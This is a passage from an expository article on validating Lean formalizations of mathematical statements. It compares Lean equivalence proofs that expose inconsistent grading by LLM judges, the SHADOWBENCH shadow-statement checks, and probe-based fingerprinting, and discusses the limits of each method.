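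| What the agents tried to prove | Cases | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| The rejected translation is equivalent to one by the other new model that GPT-5.2 accepted | 10 | 9 |
| The rejected translation is equivalent to one that human reviewers accepted | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2's stated reason for the rejection is false | 9 | 4 |

The proofs cover 15 of the 54 rejections, counting each rejection once even if it appears in two rows. Claude Opus 5.5 agents wrote the proofs, and a fixed program determined whether to accept them. The program also copied each translation into the file unchanged, so an agent couldn't make its task easier by editing the translation.

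If two translations mean the same thing, GPT-5.2 can't be right to accept one and reject the other. In one of the ten pairs, the two texts were identical, and GPT-5.2 graded them 10 and 2. The inference is weaker for the other nine pairs, which were proved equivalent, because the researchers warn that such a proof establishes only equal truth conditions. But these proofs only unfold definitions or match the hypotheses and conclusions directly, so the two statements in each pair very probably do mean the same thing.

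Even then, the proof doesn't show which grade was wrong. According to one source statement, if X is Hausdorff (a condition that separates points) and two continuous functions from X to Y agree on a dense subset, then they are equal. This is a mistake in the textbook, because Y has to be Hausdorff, not X, and both models copied it. GPT-5.2 gave one translation 4, objecting to the mathematics, and gave the other 10. Whether a translator should copy or repair such a mistake depends on what the translation is for, but GPT-5.2 followed neither policy consistently. On three other false statements it rejected Claude Opus 5.5's repairs and accepted GPT-6 Astra's literal translations, and on a fourth it did the opposite.

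Lean gives a more definite answer when a judge's reason is a mathematical claim. For example, one objection in GPT-5.2's output was that a product of two permutations was the inverse of the intended one. Computing the product in Lean showed that it was the intended permutation. This refutes the objection but doesn't prove that the rest of the translation is faithful.

Proofs can also reveal people's mistakes. The human majority had accepted a translation that omits the condition a ≤ b, but a proof in Lean showed that the statement is false without it. *Beyond Compilation* reports at least three such mistakes by the majority. These mistakes also affect comparisons that use human-accepted translations as references. In one comparison where the agents couldn't prove equivalence, the human-accepted translation used Lebesgue integrability although the source was about the Riemann integral.

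Once a person has read one translation carefully, proofs can extend that judgement to others. The researchers compared 40 translations that an expert had confirmed with 183 other translations of the same statements, all of which the model judges had accepted. BEq certified 113 of the 183 as equivalent to the confirmed translation, including 67 that were worded differently. The remaining 70 would still need a reader or a better proof search.

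### Several consequences in place of one reference

*SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single comparison with several smaller ones. Each theorem is paired with auxiliary statements, called shadows, that follow from the theorem and together imply it. For example, if the theorem is that a continuous function on a nonempty compact set attains a maximum and a minimum, one shadow could state that the function attains a maximum and another that it attains a minimum.

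A candidate T′ passes if it compiles with a complete proof and Lean accepts these implications:

```
Forward     T′ → S₁,   T′ → S₂,   …,   T′ → Sₙ
Backward    S₁ ∧ S₂ ∧ … ∧ Sₙ  →  T′
```

A candidate that covers only the maximum should fail the forward check for the minimum. The backward check is meant to catch additions, such as an extra conclusion. A failure therefore shows which part of the theorem needs attention, which a single failed comparison with a reference doesn't do.

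Logically, however, this is the same test as before. The shadows are jointly equivalent to the reference, so a candidate that passes is provably equivalent to the reference. The test also has the same problem, because every candidate that compiles comes with a proof, as does every shadow, which makes all the implications provable regardless of the candidate's content. The method can reject a candidate only because it appends proofs written in advance for the reference and tests whether they still compile with the candidate in its place, rather than searching freely for proofs. In 77% of cases the appended proof is a single `exact` command, which normally works only if the candidate has nearly the expected form.

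The benchmark contains 178 problems at postgraduate and research level. Experts read 242 compiling outputs from six agent set-ups, judged 43 faithful, and compared their judgements with the results. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Method | Outputs accepted | Of these, faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling | 242 | 43 |
| Majority of nine verdicts from three model judges | 17 | 4 |
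| BEq+ | 20 | 8 |
| Shadow checks | 40 | 40 |

The shadow checks agreed with the experts on 239 of the 242 outputs. In the other three cases, they rejected correct theorems whose supporting definitions had unexpected names or forms. None of the 40 acceptances was wrong, but with so small a sample, the true share of wrong acceptances could still be around 7%. Han and colleagues say BEq+ did badly because it compares only the final theorem and ignores the supporting definitions that these long problems depend on.

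The result for the model judges is harder to explain. They accepted 4 of the 43 faithful outputs, whereas the two judges in *Beyond Compilation* accepted 44 of the 47 that the human majority considered faithful. A different proportion of wrong candidates can't explain this gap, because recall is calculated only from the faithful ones. The problems, the prompts or the experts' standards must differ considerably between the studies. It would be useful for each group of experts to label a sample of the other study's outputs.

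Models and people also help build the benchmark before Lean compares anything. Some problems started with only English text and others with only Lean code, and Qwen3-235B, an open-weight language model, drafted the missing half. Annotators corrected the draft references and verified that they matched the English. The model also proposed the shadows and their proofs. Lean confirmed that 85% of these first drafts were complete, and experts guided the revision of the rest. During evaluation, if a candidate's definitions have unfamiliar names that fixed rules can't match, the same model tries to write a proof that connects them to the reference's definitions.

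Completeness means only that the shadows capture the reference. A wrong reference can have a complete set of shadows, and Lean will still verify it. Han and colleagues withdrew one topology problem after finding an error in its reference. When they applied the method to ProofNet, they first excluded the 31% of problems whose references were already known to be faulty. The shadow checks matched every expert verdict on Llama 3.1 8B's translations of the remaining problems, but people had already identified the faulty references, which the method can't detect.

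### Probes written from the English

Without a reference, the consequences have to come from the informal text. Mohammad and Sheikh call their version Bidirectional Provability Fingerprinting. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the English and writes probes, which are simpler statements, each with a label predicting whether it should follow.
2. A model translates the probes into Lean, and a program discards those that fail to type-check.
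3. Lean tries to prove or refute the implications between the candidate and each probe.
4. A program compares the results with the predictions and calculates a score.

The score is 1 minus the weighted share of probes whose result differs from the prediction. Scores of at least 0.93 are accepted, scores below 0.78 are rejected, and those in between go to a person. With 50 equally weighted probes, three mismatches would give 0.94 and pass, while four would give 0.92 and go to a person. Mohammad and Sheikh set the two thresholds using expert labels.

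To make the probes more discriminating, a program alters the English in a known way, for example by dropping a hypothesis or swapping two quantifiers. The model then looks for a statement that follows from exactly one of the two versions.

Version 3 of the extreme value theorem omits nonemptiness, and a probe can expose this mistake. A useful one is "the empty set has an element", labelled as something that should not follow, because Lean can derive it from version 3 in one step. But the model writing the probes has to think of the empty set, which the English statement doesn't mention. If it instead takes the statement literally and predicts that a function on the empty set attains a maximum, it repeats the misreading that produced the bad translation, and version 3 will match the prediction while version 1 will not.

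On statements altered by fixed rules, the method detected 89.6% of the changes and a model judge detected 63.3%. The method's false alarm rate was 3.0%. This test favours the method, because the probes target the same four kinds of change that the benchmark contains. The more relevant test used 384 translations by a language model and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Agreement with the experts was 0.77 for the method and 0.58 for the model judge, while two experts reached 0.81 with each other.

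Even so, the definition behind the method can't separate versions 1 and 4. Mohammad and Sheikh prove that two statements match on a rich enough set of probes exactly when they are provably equivalent, and any two theorems are provably equivalent. Yet they report detecting 94% of statements with swapped quantifiers, although their prover failed to prove only 46% of them. The method must therefore have flagged some statements that the prover had proved, and these made up at least 48% of the total. If the originals were also provable, these flags must have come from implications the prover failed to settle or from the model's labels. Mohammad and Sheikh expect stronger provers to reduce false alarms, but stronger provers could also remove some of these correct detections.

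Their guarantee that k probes catch a given kind of error with probability at least 1 − δ − kη doesn't help much either. Here δ shrinks as probes are added, and η is the chance that the prover fails on a probe that has a proof. At the reported values, k = 32 and η = 0.07, kη is 2.24, so the bound is below zero and guarantees nothing. The bound also leaves out the chance that the model labelled a probe wrongly.

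One of the paper's examples shows how easily such a label could be wrong. The source is the statement that every group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective, and the candidate is the same statement about monoids, which are like groups but need not have inverses. The method accepted the candidate, but the monoid version is false. The map that sends a pair of natural numbers (a, b) to a + b sends only (0, 0) to 0, yet it sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1. Mohammad and Sheikh describe the change from groups to monoids as a difference of convention that no probe can detect. A probe stating that this map is injective would have exposed the error, but neither the model nor the researchers came up with it.

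### Which errors need no opinion

If the reference formalization is trustworthy, a proof check can accept rewordings of it without asking a model what they mean, provided the rules exclude proofs of one statement that don't use the other. Lean can also refute a false candidate, show that its hypotheses contradict each other, or show that a judge gave equivalent formalizations different grades. The search for such proofs may fail, but any proof it finds is valid regardless of who suggested looking for it.

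Whoever vouches for the reference remains responsible for any mistake it shares with the candidate. If version 3 were the reference, the check would accept another copy of version 3 and could not accept version 1. Lean can at least prove that version 3 is false, which would alert its author. To decide how to repair it, the author would still have to return to the English statement and ask what its writer took for granted.

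If version 4 were the reference, there would be no such warning. Version 4 is true and has a short proof, and rewordings of it would pass the check. A person or a model can see that it is the wrong theorem only by comparing it with the sentence about continuous functions and maxima, and the model that wrote version 4 may well misread that sentence again.
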